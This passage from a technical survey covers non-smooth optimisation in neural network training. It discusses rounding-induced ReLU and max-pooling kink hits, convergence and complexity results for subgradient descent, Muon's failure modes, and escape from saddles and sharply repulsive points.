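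A rough calculation explains the pattern. One pass through the data computes 768 × 60,000, or about 46 million, pre-activations. If hits are independent, the 40% figure corresponds to an average of about 0.5 hits per pass, or one in 90 million pre-activations. A 64-bit number has 29 more binary digits of precision than a 32-bit number, which should make hits about 2²⁹ times rarer, so about one set of weights in a billion should have one. The common 16-bit format, float16, has 13 fewer digits of precision than a 32-bit number, which should produce thousands of hits per pass.

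The proportion of batches affected is less certain. Bertoin and colleagues give 0.0002% at 32 bits, which is too low to fit the 40% figure. Even with one image per batch, the proportion would have to be at least 0.4/60,000, or about 0.0007%.

### Does the value of ReLU′(0) affect accuracy?

Bertoin and colleagues originally reported that the choice of s matters. They trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and 32-bit numbers, using ten random initialisations for each value of s and tuning the learning rate separately each time. Test accuracy was highest near s = 0. Once s was more than about 0.1 from zero, accuracy fell and the training loss became erratic. ResNet18 was almost impossible to train when s exceeded 0.2. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, ResNet50 reached about 75% accuracy with s = 0, but only 63% and 55% in two runs with s = 1.

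Several changes to training reduced the effect:

- Batch normalisation removed it in VGG11 and the fully connected network, but not entirely in ResNet18.
- Adam made training much less sensitive to s.
- With 64-bit numbers, VGG11 did about as well with s = 1 as it did with s = 0 at 32 bits. At 16 bits, they could not train it with s = 1 at all.
- Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made no difference.

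However, the same authors published an erratum in 2023 in which, according to Boustany, they call the effect on learning "considerably less pronounced" than they first stated. The original accuracy figures are therefore not good evidence that s matters much.

The size of the original effect was also hard to explain. A hit changes one unit's contribution on one example, so a few hits among many millions of pre-activations should rarely alter training so drastically. Yet Bertoin and colleagues reported that in affected batches of the 32-bit MNIST experiment, the two gradients typically differed by 25 times the length of the s = 0 gradient.

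A replication also found modest effects. Martorella and Ramírez (2023), in *[Re]: Numerical Influence of ReLU'(0) on Backpropagation*, used Adam with batches of 128 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In the fully connected network at 32 bits, the training loss and error were unstable but seemed to oscillate around the same average for different values of s. At 16 bits they varied less but were slightly offset from one value of s to another. In MobileNet V3, the default value gave more stable results across training settings and the best overall performance. Since all the runs used Adam, which reduced the effect in the original study, they are a weak test of plain SGD.

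There is little reason to change the default of s = 0. The evidence that it is better than other values is weak, but no study here found a clearly better alternative.

### Two kinds of error in max-pooling

For max-pooling, the corresponding choice is how to divide the derivative among tied entries. Boustany compares the usual library rule, which gives all of it to the first tied entry, with one that divides it equally. The two rules can disagree for two reasons, which Boustany separates by defining two zones of parameter space:

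- In the bifurcation zone, different rules can give different gradients even in exact arithmetic. This zone has zero volume.
- In the compensation zone, some operation is at a kink, but all the rules give the same gradient in exact arithmetic. Any difference comes from rounding. This zone can have positive volume.

As an example of the compensation zone, suppose that a parameter t multiplies four pixels, each equal to 1.4, and a max-pool follows. The first rule gives a derivative of 1.4 with respect to t. The second gives the same value by adding four contributions of 1.4/4. In 32-bit arithmetic, Boustany found that the two results differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ because of rounding in the additions.

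Boustany measured both kinds of error in LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, using 1,000 sets of random weights and batches of 128 MNIST images in 32-bit precision. The two rules gave different gradients in every comparison. About 98.8% of the differences were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the scale of rounding error. The other 1.2% were much larger, with a peak around 10⁻³, and Boustany attributes them to the bifurcation zone.

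Boustany needed a cut-off to separate the two kinds of error. At 32 and 64 bits, it was the largest difference between repeated runs of the same program on a graphics processor that does not always add numbers in the same order. At 16 bits, it was the smallest nonzero difference between the gradients for s = 0 and s = 1. The table compares the results for VGG11 with those of Bertoin and colleagues for ReLU.

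| Precision | ReLU network on MNIST: weight sets with a difference | VGG11 with max-pooling on CIFAR-10: weight sets above the cut-off | VGG11: batches above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The networks and datasets also differ, so we cannot conclude from VGG11's higher figures that max-pooling is inherently more prone to ties. VGG11's first pooling layer alone receives 65,536 values per image, compared with 768 pre-activations in the fully connected network. Larger batches and batch normalisation both increased the proportion of affected batches at 32 bits, but depth made little difference.

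Despite the frequent ties, the choice between the two rules had no visible effect on training. Boustany tested mixtures that give weight 1 − β to the first rule and β to the second. When β is between 0 and 1, the mixture is a Clarke subgradient of the pooling operation. Larger values give derivatives that no library would normally use. For a four-way tie with β = 10,000, the first entry gets a derivative of −7,499 and each of the others gets 2,500.

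In VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 32 bits, test accuracy was about the same for all tested values of β up to 1,000. It dropped at β = 10,000, but batch normalisation or Adam prevented the instability. At 16 bits, training was stable for β up to 100, but gradients exploded for values above 1,000, even with batch normalisation.

Boustany recommends β = 1 because it gives the shortest subgradient of the pooling operation. The experiments support avoiding very large derivatives, but they give no practical reason to prefer β = 1 to the library default of β = 0.

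### Counting the points a computer can represent

A computer can store only finitely many parameter values, so we can't infer from the kinks' zero volume how many of those values lie on kinks. Boustany cites Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), who study whether automatic differentiation is correct at such parameter values in networks without max-pooling.

A simple count shows how much the fraction of parameter settings on a kink depends on numerical precision. Suppose that every ReLU has its own bias, that each parameter can take M values, and that the network's computations have no rounding error. For each unit and example, if we fix all the other parameters, at most one value of the unit's bias makes its pre-activation zero. So at most a fraction 1/M of all parameter settings puts that unit on its kink for that example. With K pairs of units and examples, at most a fraction K/M of the settings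 puts any unit on its kink for any example.

For the network with three hidden layers of 256 units, K is about 46 million. The 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion finite numbers, so the bound is 1.1%. At 64 bits, the bound is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The float16 format has only 63,488 finite numbers, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

The 40% that Bertoin and colleagues measured at 32 bits is much higher than 1.1%, but the two figures are compatible. The 1.1% count gives every representable number equal weight, including very large and very small ones, whereas initial weights come from a narrow range. It also leaves out rounding within the network, which can turn a small nonzero pre-activation into zero.

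Backpropagation can still return a Clarke subgradient when training lands on a kink. When Park, Chun and Lee trained image classifiers, their sufficient conditions for this held at every step they checked, as the previous section described.

The measurements of hit frequency come from image classifiers that are small by current standards, and the oldest date from 2021, so they can't be assumed to hold for large models or newer number formats. For example, bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has 8 significant binary digits, compared with 11 in float16. By the same rough scaling as above, exact hits should be about eight times as common with pre-activations computed in bfloat16 as in float16. Many systems add up the products in 32-bit arithmetic and round only the result, which would change that estimate.

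## Does gradient descent converge on a non-smooth loss, and how fast?

Gradient descent with shrinking steps converges in a limited sense on the loss of an ordinary ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling network. If the parameters stay bounded, the loss tends to a limit and the parameters approach the set of critical points. It is harder to determine whether they settle at a single point, and the proved convergence rates are far too slow to explain how quickly networks train.

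### The convergence theorem

Davis and colleagues study the update

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − α_k(g_k + ξ_k)

Here α_k is the step size, g_k is a Clarke subgradient of the loss L at θ_k, and ξ_k is the random error that comes from using a batch instead of the whole dataset. They assume:

- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- With probability one, the iterates θ_k stay in some bounded region.
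- Given everything that has happened so far, the error ξ_k has mean zero, and its variance stays bounded as long as the iterates do.
- The loss is locally Lipschitz and definable.

Then, with probability one, L(θ_k) converges and every limit point of the iterates is critical in Clarke's sense. A limit point is a point that some subsequence of the iterates converges to. Steps proportional to 1/k or k^(−3/4) meet the first condition. Steps proportional to 1/√k don't, because their squares are proportional to 1/k and add up to infinity.

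The proof starts by drawing a curve through the iterates. It places θ_k at time α_1 + … + α_(k−1) and joins successive points with straight lines. Since the step sizes add up to infinity, the curve is defined for all future times. Its velocity on each segment is −(g_k + ξ_k), so it differs from a gradient flow because it includes the noise ξ_k and uses a subgradient g_k from the start of the segment instead of the current point.

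Both errors tend to zero as k grows. The first is the noise that builds up from step k onwards, which is the sum of α_j ξ_j. Its variance is at most a constant times the sum of α_j² over the same steps, and this bound tends to zero because the α_j² have a finite sum. The second error tends to zero because the segments get shorter.

Starting the curve at later and later times, and resetting time to zero at each start, gives a sequence of curves. Apart from the vanishing noise, these curves have bounded speed, so a subsequence converges uniformly on every finite time interval. The limit's velocity comes from averages of subgradients at points that converge to the same point. Since the Clarke subdifferential is convex and has a closed graph, minus this velocity is also a Clarke subgradient, so the limit is a gradient flow.

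The proof doesn't require the flow to be unique. Different sequences of cuts may converge to different flows, even from the same point, but by the energy identity, the loss strictly decreases along every gradient flow that starts at a noncritical point.

The loss can still rise from one step to the next, so the proof has to rule out endless oscillation. Let ℓ be the lowest level that the losses L(θ_k) keep approaching, and suppose they don't converge to it. Then for every small enough ε, they climb from below ℓ + ε to above ℓ + 2ε infinitely often. Late steps are too short to jump across this band. Starting the curve through the iterates at the last iterate below ℓ + ε before each climb, and taking a limit, gives a gradient flow that starts at a loss of exactly ℓ + ε. If its starting point is not critical, the loss along the flow drops below ℓ + ε within some time T and never exceeds ℓ +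 ε on the way. The iterates stay close to the flow up to time T, so their loss also drops below ℓ + ε before it can reach ℓ + 2ε. This contradicts the choice of the last iterate below ℓ + ε before the climb.

This argument works only if there are arbitrarily small values of ε for which no critical point has loss ℓ + ε, which a Sard-type condition guarantees. The loss is smooth on each stratum, and a Clarke critical point is also an ordinary critical point of the loss restricted to its stratum. By Sard's theorem, the values of a sufficiently smooth function at its critical points form a set of zero length. There are finitely many strata, so the critical values of the whole loss also form a set of zero length. In the one-parameter example with target 1, w = 1 and every w ≤ 0 are critical, but the only critical values are 0 and 1/2.

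It follows that every limit point is critical. If a limit point θ* were not critical, a gradient flow from θ* would take the loss from ℓ to below ℓ. The iterates would follow such a flow infinitely often, so their loss could not converge to ℓ.

### From Clarke subgradients to backpropagation

Training software can violate the assumption that g_k is a Clarke subgradient of the average loss. Backpropagation may return some other vector at a kink. Even if it returned a Clarke subgradient for every batch, the average over batches could fall outside the Clarke subdifferential of L, as with the losses 2·ReLU(x) and −2·ReLU(−x) in the previous section.

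Bolte and Pauwels solve both problems by running the same kind of proof with a conservative field D, the larger generalised gradient that contains every possible output of backpropagation. Averages of conservative fields are again conservative fields, so batches cause no difficulty. The differential inclusion becomes

dθ/dt ∈ −conv D(θ)

where conv D(θ) is the convex hull of D(θ). The chain rule still holds along paths, so the loss falls along every solution that starts outside the critical set. For definable losses the Sard-type condition also holds, and the loss at the iterates converges.

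The theorem now guarantees only that conv D contains zero at each limit point, which is a weaker condition than being Clarke critical. Since conv D contains the Clarke subdifferential, every Clarke critical point meets this condition, but other points may too. Those other points depend on how the program computes the loss. The theorem therefore allows limit points such as the false critical point at x = 0 in the earlier program for (1/2)(x − 1)².

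A random start removes this drawback in exact arithmetic. If the step sizes are c·a_k for a fixed schedule a_k, the previous section's argument for a constant step size applies to each step for almost every c. Because there are countably many steps, it also applies to all of them at once for almost every c. For such c, if the starting point has a probability density, the iterates avoid the kinks with probability one, so the theorem of Davis and colleagues applies with Clarke's notion of critical point.

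### When do the iterates stay bounded?

The assumption that the weights stay bounded is the hardest to check, and it is false in some ordinary training problems. For example, in the small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the weights grow without limit as the logistic loss tends to zero.

The squared loss can have the same problem. Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses for gradient descent*, point out that if the loss has no global minimum, any sequence of parameters whose loss tends to the infimum must go to infinity. This happens when a network with one hidden layer of at least two ReLUs learns a step function from a continuous range of inputs. The combination

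n·ReLU(x − a) − n·ReLU(x − a − 1/n)

is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/n. It fits the step better and better as n grows, but no finite n fits it exactly. Jentzen and Riekert prove that a global minimum does exist if the target is Lipschitz and the network has one hidden layer, one input and one output. That removes this reason for divergence but does not prove that gradient descent stays bounded.

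Weight decay helps keep the weights bounded during training. It adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which makes the loss coercive, meaning that it tends to infinity in every direction. Chzhen and Schechtman recall that gradient descent on a coercive semialgebraic loss stays in a bounded region if its constant step size is small enough for the starting point. The starting point matters because the loss of a network with two trained layers can grow like the fourth power of the weights. On the loss w⁴/4, for example, the update w − ηw³ with step size η diverges whenever |w| exceeds √(2/η), which is about 14 for η = 0.01.

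Projecting the parameters back into a fixed bounded set after every step also guarantees boundedness. Davis and colleagues extend their theorem to this method, but a limit point may then lie on the edge of the set, where the loss still decreases in a direction that leaves the set. They also consider a method that handles a convex penalty with a separate minimisation at each step, and give conditions under which a penalty that grows fast enough keeps the iterates bounded.

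### What changes with a constant step size

With a constant step size, the squares of the steps add up to infinity, so the theorem no longer applies. Its conclusion can also fail, because the zigzag on |x| and the batch noise in SGD both persist.

Part of the proof still holds for a non-smooth loss. Over any fixed length of time, the curve through the iterates approaches the set of gradient flows as the step size tends to zero. Earlier results that follow from this, summarised by Chzhen and Schechtman, show that the iterates reach a neighbourhood of the critical points if the steps are small enough. These results don't bound the size of the neighbourhood or the time taken to reach it, and they don't specify how small the steps must be. They therefore give no guarantee for a particular step size, such as those in the edge-of-stability experiments.

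### Convergence of the loss and of the parameters

The parameters may not converge even if the loss does. If every point on a curve is critical and has the same loss, the iterates could drift along the curve forever.

Gradient flow cannot do this on a definable loss if it stays bounded. The reason is the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality. For piecewise polynomial losses, it states that near a critical point with loss L*, every subgradient g satisfies

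‖g‖ ≥ c·|L(θ) − L*|^a

for some c > 0 and some exponent a between 0 and 1. The loss therefore cannot be too flat while it is still above L*. Take g to be the shortest subgradient, whose length is the speed of the flow. The energy identity then gives

d/dt (L − L*)^(1−a) = −(1 − a)(L − L*)^(−a)·‖g‖² ≤ −(1 − a)c·‖g‖

so the distance travelled is at most (L − L*)^(1−a)/((1 − a)c), with L taken at the start. A path of finite length converges to a single point. Jentzen and Riekert use inequalities of this type for deep ReLU networks trained on a continuous range of inputs. If the target and the input density are piecewise polynomial, every flow that does not go to infinity converges to a critical point, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t.

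The same argument fails for gradient descent because the iterates can zigzag over an infinite distance and still converge. With step sizes 1/k on |x|, they tend to zero but travel a total distance of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

Ríos-Zertuche (2020), in *Examples of pathological dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path-differentiable functions*, constructs a loss on the plane for which the parameters never converge. It is close to the distance from the unit circle, so every point on the circle is a minimum. The i-th iterate is

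(1 + (−1)^i/i)·(cos φ_i, sin φ_i), where φ_i = Σ 1/(k log k), summed from k = 2 to i

The i-th iterate is at distance 1/i from the circle, alternately inside and outside it, and the angle φ_i increases a little at each step. Ríos-Zertuche tilts the loss within a tiny disc around each iterate so that minus the gradient points exactly at the next one. The step sizes are about 2/i, so they meet the usual conditions. The loss at the i-th iterate is 1/i, which tends to zero. But the sum of 1/(k log k) is infinite, so the iterates go round the circle forever and every point on it is a limit point.

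The motion is extremely slow. The angle grows like log log i, so a full lap that starts at step i ends near step i^535. The example is still a serious obstacle to a general proof, because the loss has a stratification that satisfies the conditions in the theorem of Davis and colleagues, it satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, and its gradient flow converges. Assuming that the iterates avoid kinks wouldn't rule out the example either, because the loss is smooth around every iterate.

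A second example by Ríos-Zertuche shows why the Sard-type condition matters. The loss is path-differentiable but violates the condition, and L(θ_k) itself never converges but keeps returning to every value between 0 and 1. Some limit points are not critical.

Requiring the loss to be definable rules out the circle example. The distance from the circle is definable, so if the loss were too, the set where they differ would have finitely many connected pieces. But that set has infinitely many, with at least one around each iterate.

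Lai and Song (2025), in *On the diameter of subgradient sequences in o-minimal structures*, prove that a bounded sequence of iterates converges to a single critical point if the step sizes decrease and stay between two positive multiples of 1/k at step k. The loss must be locally Lipschitz and definable in a polynomially bounded structure, where no function of a single variable eventually grows faster than every power. Such losses include piecewise polynomials, and therefore the squared loss of a ReLU network. The exponential function on the whole line violates the growth condition, but most smooth activations and losses satisfy it on a bounded region.

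Lai and Song bound the diameter of a stretch of iterates, the greatest distance between any two of them, instead of the length of the path through them. They project the iterates onto nearby strata, which removes the zigzag, and apply a Łojasiewicz-type inequality along each stratum. The bound has a term for the fall in loss, as in the argument for the flow, and further terms that depend on the step sizes. For steps of order 1/k, all these terms tend to zero as the stretch starts later, so the iterates converge. The bound also allows step sizes that shrink slightly more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on exponents specific to the loss.

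The theorem covers only full-batch gradient descent without noise, not SGD. Its step sizes can also make convergence very slow in practice. For example, with a step size of 0.1/k at step k on the smooth loss x²/2, x is still at about 24% of its starting value after a million steps.

### How to measure progress near a kink

None of these theorems bounds the time to convergence. For a smooth loss, the descent lemma gives such a bound. If the gradient g has Lipschitz constant β, each step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the initial loss and its infimum, so gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most ε within about 2βΔ/ε² steps. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound.

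On |x|, the gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so its size doesn't show how close gradient descent is to the minimum. For weakly convex losses, progress can be measured by the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss, whose length shrinks like k^(−1/4) after k steps. But losses with concave kinks from ReLUs are not weakly convex.

Another option is to look for a point within distance δ of one that has a subgradient of length at most ε. Guy Kornowski and Ohad Shamir show in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) that on some Lipschitz functions, the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

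*Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (2020) therefore uses a weaker goal, based on the Goldstein subdifferential, which Allen Goldstein introduced in 1977. At θ, this set is the convex hull of all Clarke subgradients at points within distance δ of θ. The point θ is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if the set contains a vector of length at most ε. For |x|, every point within δ of zero qualifies, because the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero.

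A Goldstein stationary point need not be near any point with a small gradient. Consider the smooth function

f(x, y) = e^x·cos y

The gradient of e^x cos y is (e^x cos y, −e^x sin y), which has length e^x and so is never zero. At the points (0, π/2) and (0, −π/2), the gradients are (0, −1) and (0, 1), which average to zero. The origin is therefore (π/2, 0)-Goldstein stationary, although every gradient within that distance is longer than 0.2. With a much smaller radius δ, the gradients near the origin can no longer average to zero, because the gradient of this function turns slowly, but the gradient of a non-smooth function can turn over an arbitrarily short distance.

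### Upper and lower bounds for Goldstein stationarity

Some methods reach the weaker goal in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of parameters. Let g be the shortest vector in the Goldstein subdifferential. By a mean value theorem, a move of length δ along −g changes the loss by −δ⟨v, g⟩/‖g‖ for some v in the set. Since g is the shortest vector in a convex set, ⟨v, g⟩ is at least ‖g‖², so the loss falls by at least δ‖g‖. While ‖g‖ exceeds ε, each move lowers the loss by more than δε, so there can be at most Δ/(δε) such moves.

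An algorithm cannot compute g exactly, but it can find a good enough direction by combining about G²/ε² gradients from nearby points, where G is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The total is about

ΔG²/(δε³)

gradients. With Δ = G = 1 and δ = ε = 0.01, this is 100 million, up to a constant factor. The corresponding figure for a smooth loss with βΔ = 1 is 10,000.

Kornowski (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* that this total is the best possible up to a constant factor, even with exact gradients. The previous best lower bound was of order 1/ε². The proof constructs a function whose variables form about 1/(δε) blocks, each with about 1/ε² variables. Within a block, each gradient reveals at most one new variable, and the next block stays hidden until the algorithm has made substantial progress in the current one. The bound applies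 to methods that start at zero and change a variable only after an earlier subgradient had a nonzero entry for it, which includes essentially all standard first-order methods.

Kornowski compares the four cases as follows, leaving out constants such as Δ and G:

| Loss | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Non-smooth | 1/(δε³) | 1/(δε³) |

On smooth losses, noise makes the problem harder. On non-smooth ones it doesn't change the order of the bound.

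Assuming that the loss is definable does not avoid the lower bound, because Kornowski's function combines polynomials, medians, ReLUs and a square root and is therefore semialgebraic. However, the function is not the loss of an ordinary network, and it has about as many variables as there are steps in the lower bound. The result therefore rules out a better general guarantee but does not show that training a given network must be slow.

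The upper bound does not apply to plain gradient descent either, because it relies on specially designed algorithms that use randomness to choose where to evaluate gradients. *On the Complexity of Deterministic Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) shows that any guarantee for a deterministic algorithm must depend on the number of parameters. For problems with constraints, *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of parameters for any deterministic method that uses only local information about the loss. The bound holds for any step-size rule. Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic, so a useful rate for it must rely on additional structure in the loss.

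### Rates along the strata

Chzhen and Schechtman use the strata as that structure. The iterates, projected onto a nearby stratum, approximately follow ordinary gradient descent on the loss restricted to that stratum. To measure progress, they choose a stratum for each iterate θ_k, project θ_k onto it, and compute G_k, the gradient with respect to θ_k of the loss at the projected point. In the example |x| + y, G_k near the kink excludes the slope of |x| and keeps the slope in y.

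Let R be the number of different dimensions among the strata, minus one. The loss |x| + y has two half-planes and a line between them, so R = 1. For a constant step size η and K steps, the average of ‖G_k‖² is at most a constant times

(fall in loss)/(ηK) + η^(b−a) + η^(2a)

where the exponents satisfy a < b < 1/(R + 1). The first term is the same as for a smooth loss. The second comes from moves between strata, when one restricted loss replaces another, and the third from the distance between the iterates and their strata. A small η reduces the last two terms but increases the first. With b = 3a, b = 1/(R + 2) and the best choice of η, all three are of the same order, and

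(1/K)·Σ ‖G_k‖² ≤ C·K^(−2/(3R+8))

These are the first convergence rates for the plain subgradient method on general semialgebraic functions. They become slow very quickly as R grows:

| R | Bound on the average squared gradient | Factor by which K must grow to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C·K^(−2/11) | about 45 |
| 2 | C·K^(−1/7) | 128 |
| 5 | C·K^(−2/23) | about 2,900 |
| 10 | C·K^(−1/19) | 524,288 |

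In a network, kink surfaces can intersect in sets of many different dimensions, so R could be almost as large as the number of parameters. For the first section's ReLU network, which has 656,810 parameters, halving the bound could then take up to 2^985,219 times as many steps.

That figure is a worst case. The bound holds for every stratification that meets the conditions, so we can choose the one with the smallest R. Chzhen and Schechtman also expect that strata far from the actual path could be left out, which might greatly reduce R, but they don't prove a rate that leaves them out. No one has measured how many dimensions a real training run encounters.

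Even for moderate R, the guarantee is weak. With R = 10 and a million steps, the prescribed step size is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is 0.48·C, where C is unknown. A nearby stratum of the lowest dimension may be up to 0.70 away. If that stratum is a single point, the loss restricted to it has zero gradient by definition, even if the full loss can still decrease from there. The function x + ReLU(x) has such a point at x = 0, where its slope changes from 1 to 2. In an appendix, Chzhen and Schechtman discuss how to avoid these spurious points. The theorem also requires the iterates to stay in a compact set fixed in advance, whereas the theorem of Davis and colleagues only requires them to stay bounded, and the bound can differ from run to run.

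### Momentum, Adam and Muon

Most large networks use other optimisers, which keep a running average of past gradients, called the momentum. Proofs for these methods often follow the plan above, but replace the loss with a combination of the loss and the momentum. This combination does not always decrease, and for some methods the limiting behaviour depends on how the momentum changes with the step size.

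Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, averages gradients G with the rule M ← βM + (1 − β)G, then orthogonalises M by setting its nonzero singular values to 1 and keeping its singular vectors. Lai, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum*, prove that for every fixed β with 0 ≤ β < 1, there is a convex Lipschitz loss on which Muon fails to approach the minimum from almost every starting point. No choice of step sizes based on the gradients seen so far prevents this.

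The case β = 0 shows how a kink causes the failure. Let the weight matrix be diagonal with entries x and y, and let

L(x, y) = |x − y| + (1/2)|x + y|

For a diagonal matrix, orthogonalisation replaces each entry with its sign. When x + y > 0, the gradient is (3/2, −1/2) if x > y and (−1/2, 3/2) if x < y. The signs are opposite in both cases, so each update changes x and y by equal and opposite amounts. If x + y starts at 1, it stays at 1 and the loss never falls below 1/2, unless an iterate lands exactly on the kink x = y. If a smooth function replaced |x − y|, its slope would shrink near x = y, and the other term would eventually determine the signs.

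Lai and colleagues restore convergence by letting β approach 1 as the step size η_t shrinks, with β_t = 1 − τη_t for a constant τ > 0. In the continuous-time limit, if P is the orthogonalised momentum,

dW/dt = −P and dM/dt = τ(G − M)

The loss changes at the rate −⟨G, P⟩. If S is the sum of the singular values of M, then S/τ changes at the rate ⟨G, P⟩ − S. The loss plus S/τ therefore changes at the rate −S, so it decreases until the momentum vanishes. The rest of the proof resembles that for SGD and again assumes bounded iterates. The failures occur on specially constructed losses, so they do not show that Muon with fixed momentum fails on real networks.

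According to Lai and colleagues, earlier analyses of heavy-ball momentum and Adam-type methods on non-smooth losses link momentum to step size in related ways. Kornowski notes that finite-time results for Adam use a relaxation of Goldstein stationarity, which allows gradients from any distance but adds a penalty of λ times the mean squared distance. Finding a point that meets this relaxed condition takes on the order of λ^(1/2)/ε^(7/2) gradients, and Kornowski proves that this order is also the best possible.

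The same approach extends to training across several machines. *Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-type Methods with Communication Compression for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Xiao and Liu, 2026) proves convergence to critical points when machines exchange compressed messages with their neighbours, including for methods with momentum. The proof assumes that the loss is path-differentiable and coercive, so it does not cover an unpenalised network loss that stays bounded as some weights go to infinity.

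## Can training settle at a point that is not a minimum?

The convergence theorems in the previous section guarantee only that gradient descent approaches critical points, and a critical point in Clarke's sense can be a maximum. The function −|x| has slope 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is [−1, 1]. This interval contains 0, so zero is a critical point, although −|x| falls in both directions from there.

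### Ranking the critical points

A ReLU network with one parameter has points of this kind and several others. Let f(x) = ReLU(x + b), train only b, and take three examples: input 1 with target 2, input 0 with target −2, and input −1 with target 9. The loss is

L(b) = (1/6)·[(ReLU(b + 1) − 2)² + (ReLU(b) + 2)² + (ReLU(b − 1) − 9)²]

It has kinks at b = −1, 0 and 1.

We can distinguish the loss's critical points using the three types of subgradient from earlier sections. A Fréchet subgradient gives a linear lower bound on the loss that holds to first order. The limiting subgradients also include limits of Fréchet subgradients from nearby points, and the Clarke subgradients also include averages of limiting subgradients. The last three columns of the table show whether 0 belongs to each set.

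| b | Slope on the left, right | Loss | What the point is | Fréchet | Limiting | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 0, 0 | 14.83 | flat region | yes | yes | yes |
| −1 | 0, −2/3 | 14.83 | edge of the flat region | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | −1/3, 1/3 | 14.33 | local minimum | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1, −2 | 15 | local maximum | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 13 | global minimum | yes | yes | yes |

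At every local minimum, 0 is a Fréchet subgradient, and each later column gives a weaker condition than the one before. Even the Fréchet condition, the strongest of the three, does not guarantee a minimum, since −x² satisfies it at x = 0, which is a maximum. Backpropagation can also create false critical points, where it returns 0 although none of the three conditions holds.

With small steps, gradient descent reaches the global minimum only if it starts to the right of b = 1. If it starts between −1 and 1, it ends up zigzagging around the local minimum at 0, and if it starts below −1, it never moves. It does not approach the maximum at b = 1, because the slopes on both sides push it away. But in more than one dimension, such a push does not always prevent convergence.

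### Saddles that lie along a kink

The function |z| − y² has a convex kink along the line z = 0, where it equals −y², so the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent zigzags across this line, and any nonzero y grows. If y is zero, it stays zero and the iterates remain near the saddle.

Noise prevents this. With step sizes γ_k and independent noise ξ_k in the y direction, the update is y_(k+1) = (1 + 2γ_k)y_k + γ_k ξ_k. If P_n is the product of the first n growth factors 1 + 2γ_k, then

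y_n = P_n · (y_0 + Σ γ_k ξ_k / P_(k+1)), summed over k < n

The product P_n tends to infinity because the step sizes sum to infinity. So y_n can tend to zero only if the random sum converges to exactly −y_0, which has probability zero when the noise has a density.

Bianchi, Hachem and Schechtman (2021), in *Stochastic Subgradient Descent Escapes Active Strict Saddles on Weakly Convex Functions*, prove a general version. They replace the line with an active manifold, a smooth surface along which the loss is smooth and off which all nearby subgradients are longer than some positive constant. An active strict saddle is a critical point on such a surface at which the loss curves downwards in some direction along the surface. Their theorem needs two conditions near the saddle:

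- Outside the surface, minus any subgradient points back towards it, at a speed above some positive constant.
- The component of a subgradient along the surface differs from the gradient of the restricted loss by at most a multiple of the distance between the two points.

The first condition keeps the iterates close to the surface. The second ensures that their projections onto the surface follow noisy gradient descent on a smooth function, and an argument like the one for y_n applies. The noise must have mean zero and bounded fourth moments, and it must not die out in directions where the function curves downward. With step sizes of order k^(−α), where 1/2 < α ≤ 1, the probability that SGD converges to the saddle is then zero.

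If a loss is definable and weakly convex, then for almost every vector u, subtracting the linear function ⟨u, θ⟩ gives a tilted loss that satisfies both conditions. The tilted loss has finitely many Clarke critical points, each a local minimum or an active strict saddle. If the noise acts in every direction, SGD on the tilted loss therefore either leaves every bounded region or converges to a local minimum.

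Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2021), in *Active manifolds, stratifications, and convergence to local minima in nonsmooth optimization*, extend this conclusion to subdifferentially regular losses, for which every Clarke subgradient is also a Fréchet subgradient. They conjecture that regularity is unnecessary. The conjecture matters for ReLU networks because their losses can have concave kinks. A concave kink has no Fréchet subgradients, so a loss with even one is not regular. The example above has two, at b = −1 and b = 1.

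### Sharply repulsive points

Without weak convexity, critical points that are neither local minima nor active strict saddles can remain after tilting. Bianchi and colleagues give the example |z| − |y|, whose Clarke subdifferential at the origin is the square [−1, 1]². The origin is still a critical point of this type after a tilt by any vector shorter than 1.

A point is called sharply repulsive if it minimises the loss along its active manifold and 0 is a Clarke subgradient there but not a limiting one. The manifold can be a single point, and then the first condition holds automatically. The maximum at b = 1 in the one-parameter network is sharply repulsive, so such points do occur in ReLU losses.

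Generic critical points of a definable loss are local minima, active strict saddles or sharply repulsive points. In the first version of their paper, Bianchi and colleagues claimed that SGD avoids active strict saddles even without weak convexity, but a reviewer found that the proof relied on an incorrect theorem. The published version left open whether SGD converges to local minima on generic definable losses when weak convexity is not assumed.

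### A two-step cycle that traps training

In October 2026, Li and Hu (2026), in *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points*, showed that the answer depends on the noise. Their counterexample is the function

f(x, y) = √(x² + y²) − min(x, y) − 2·max(0, −x − y)

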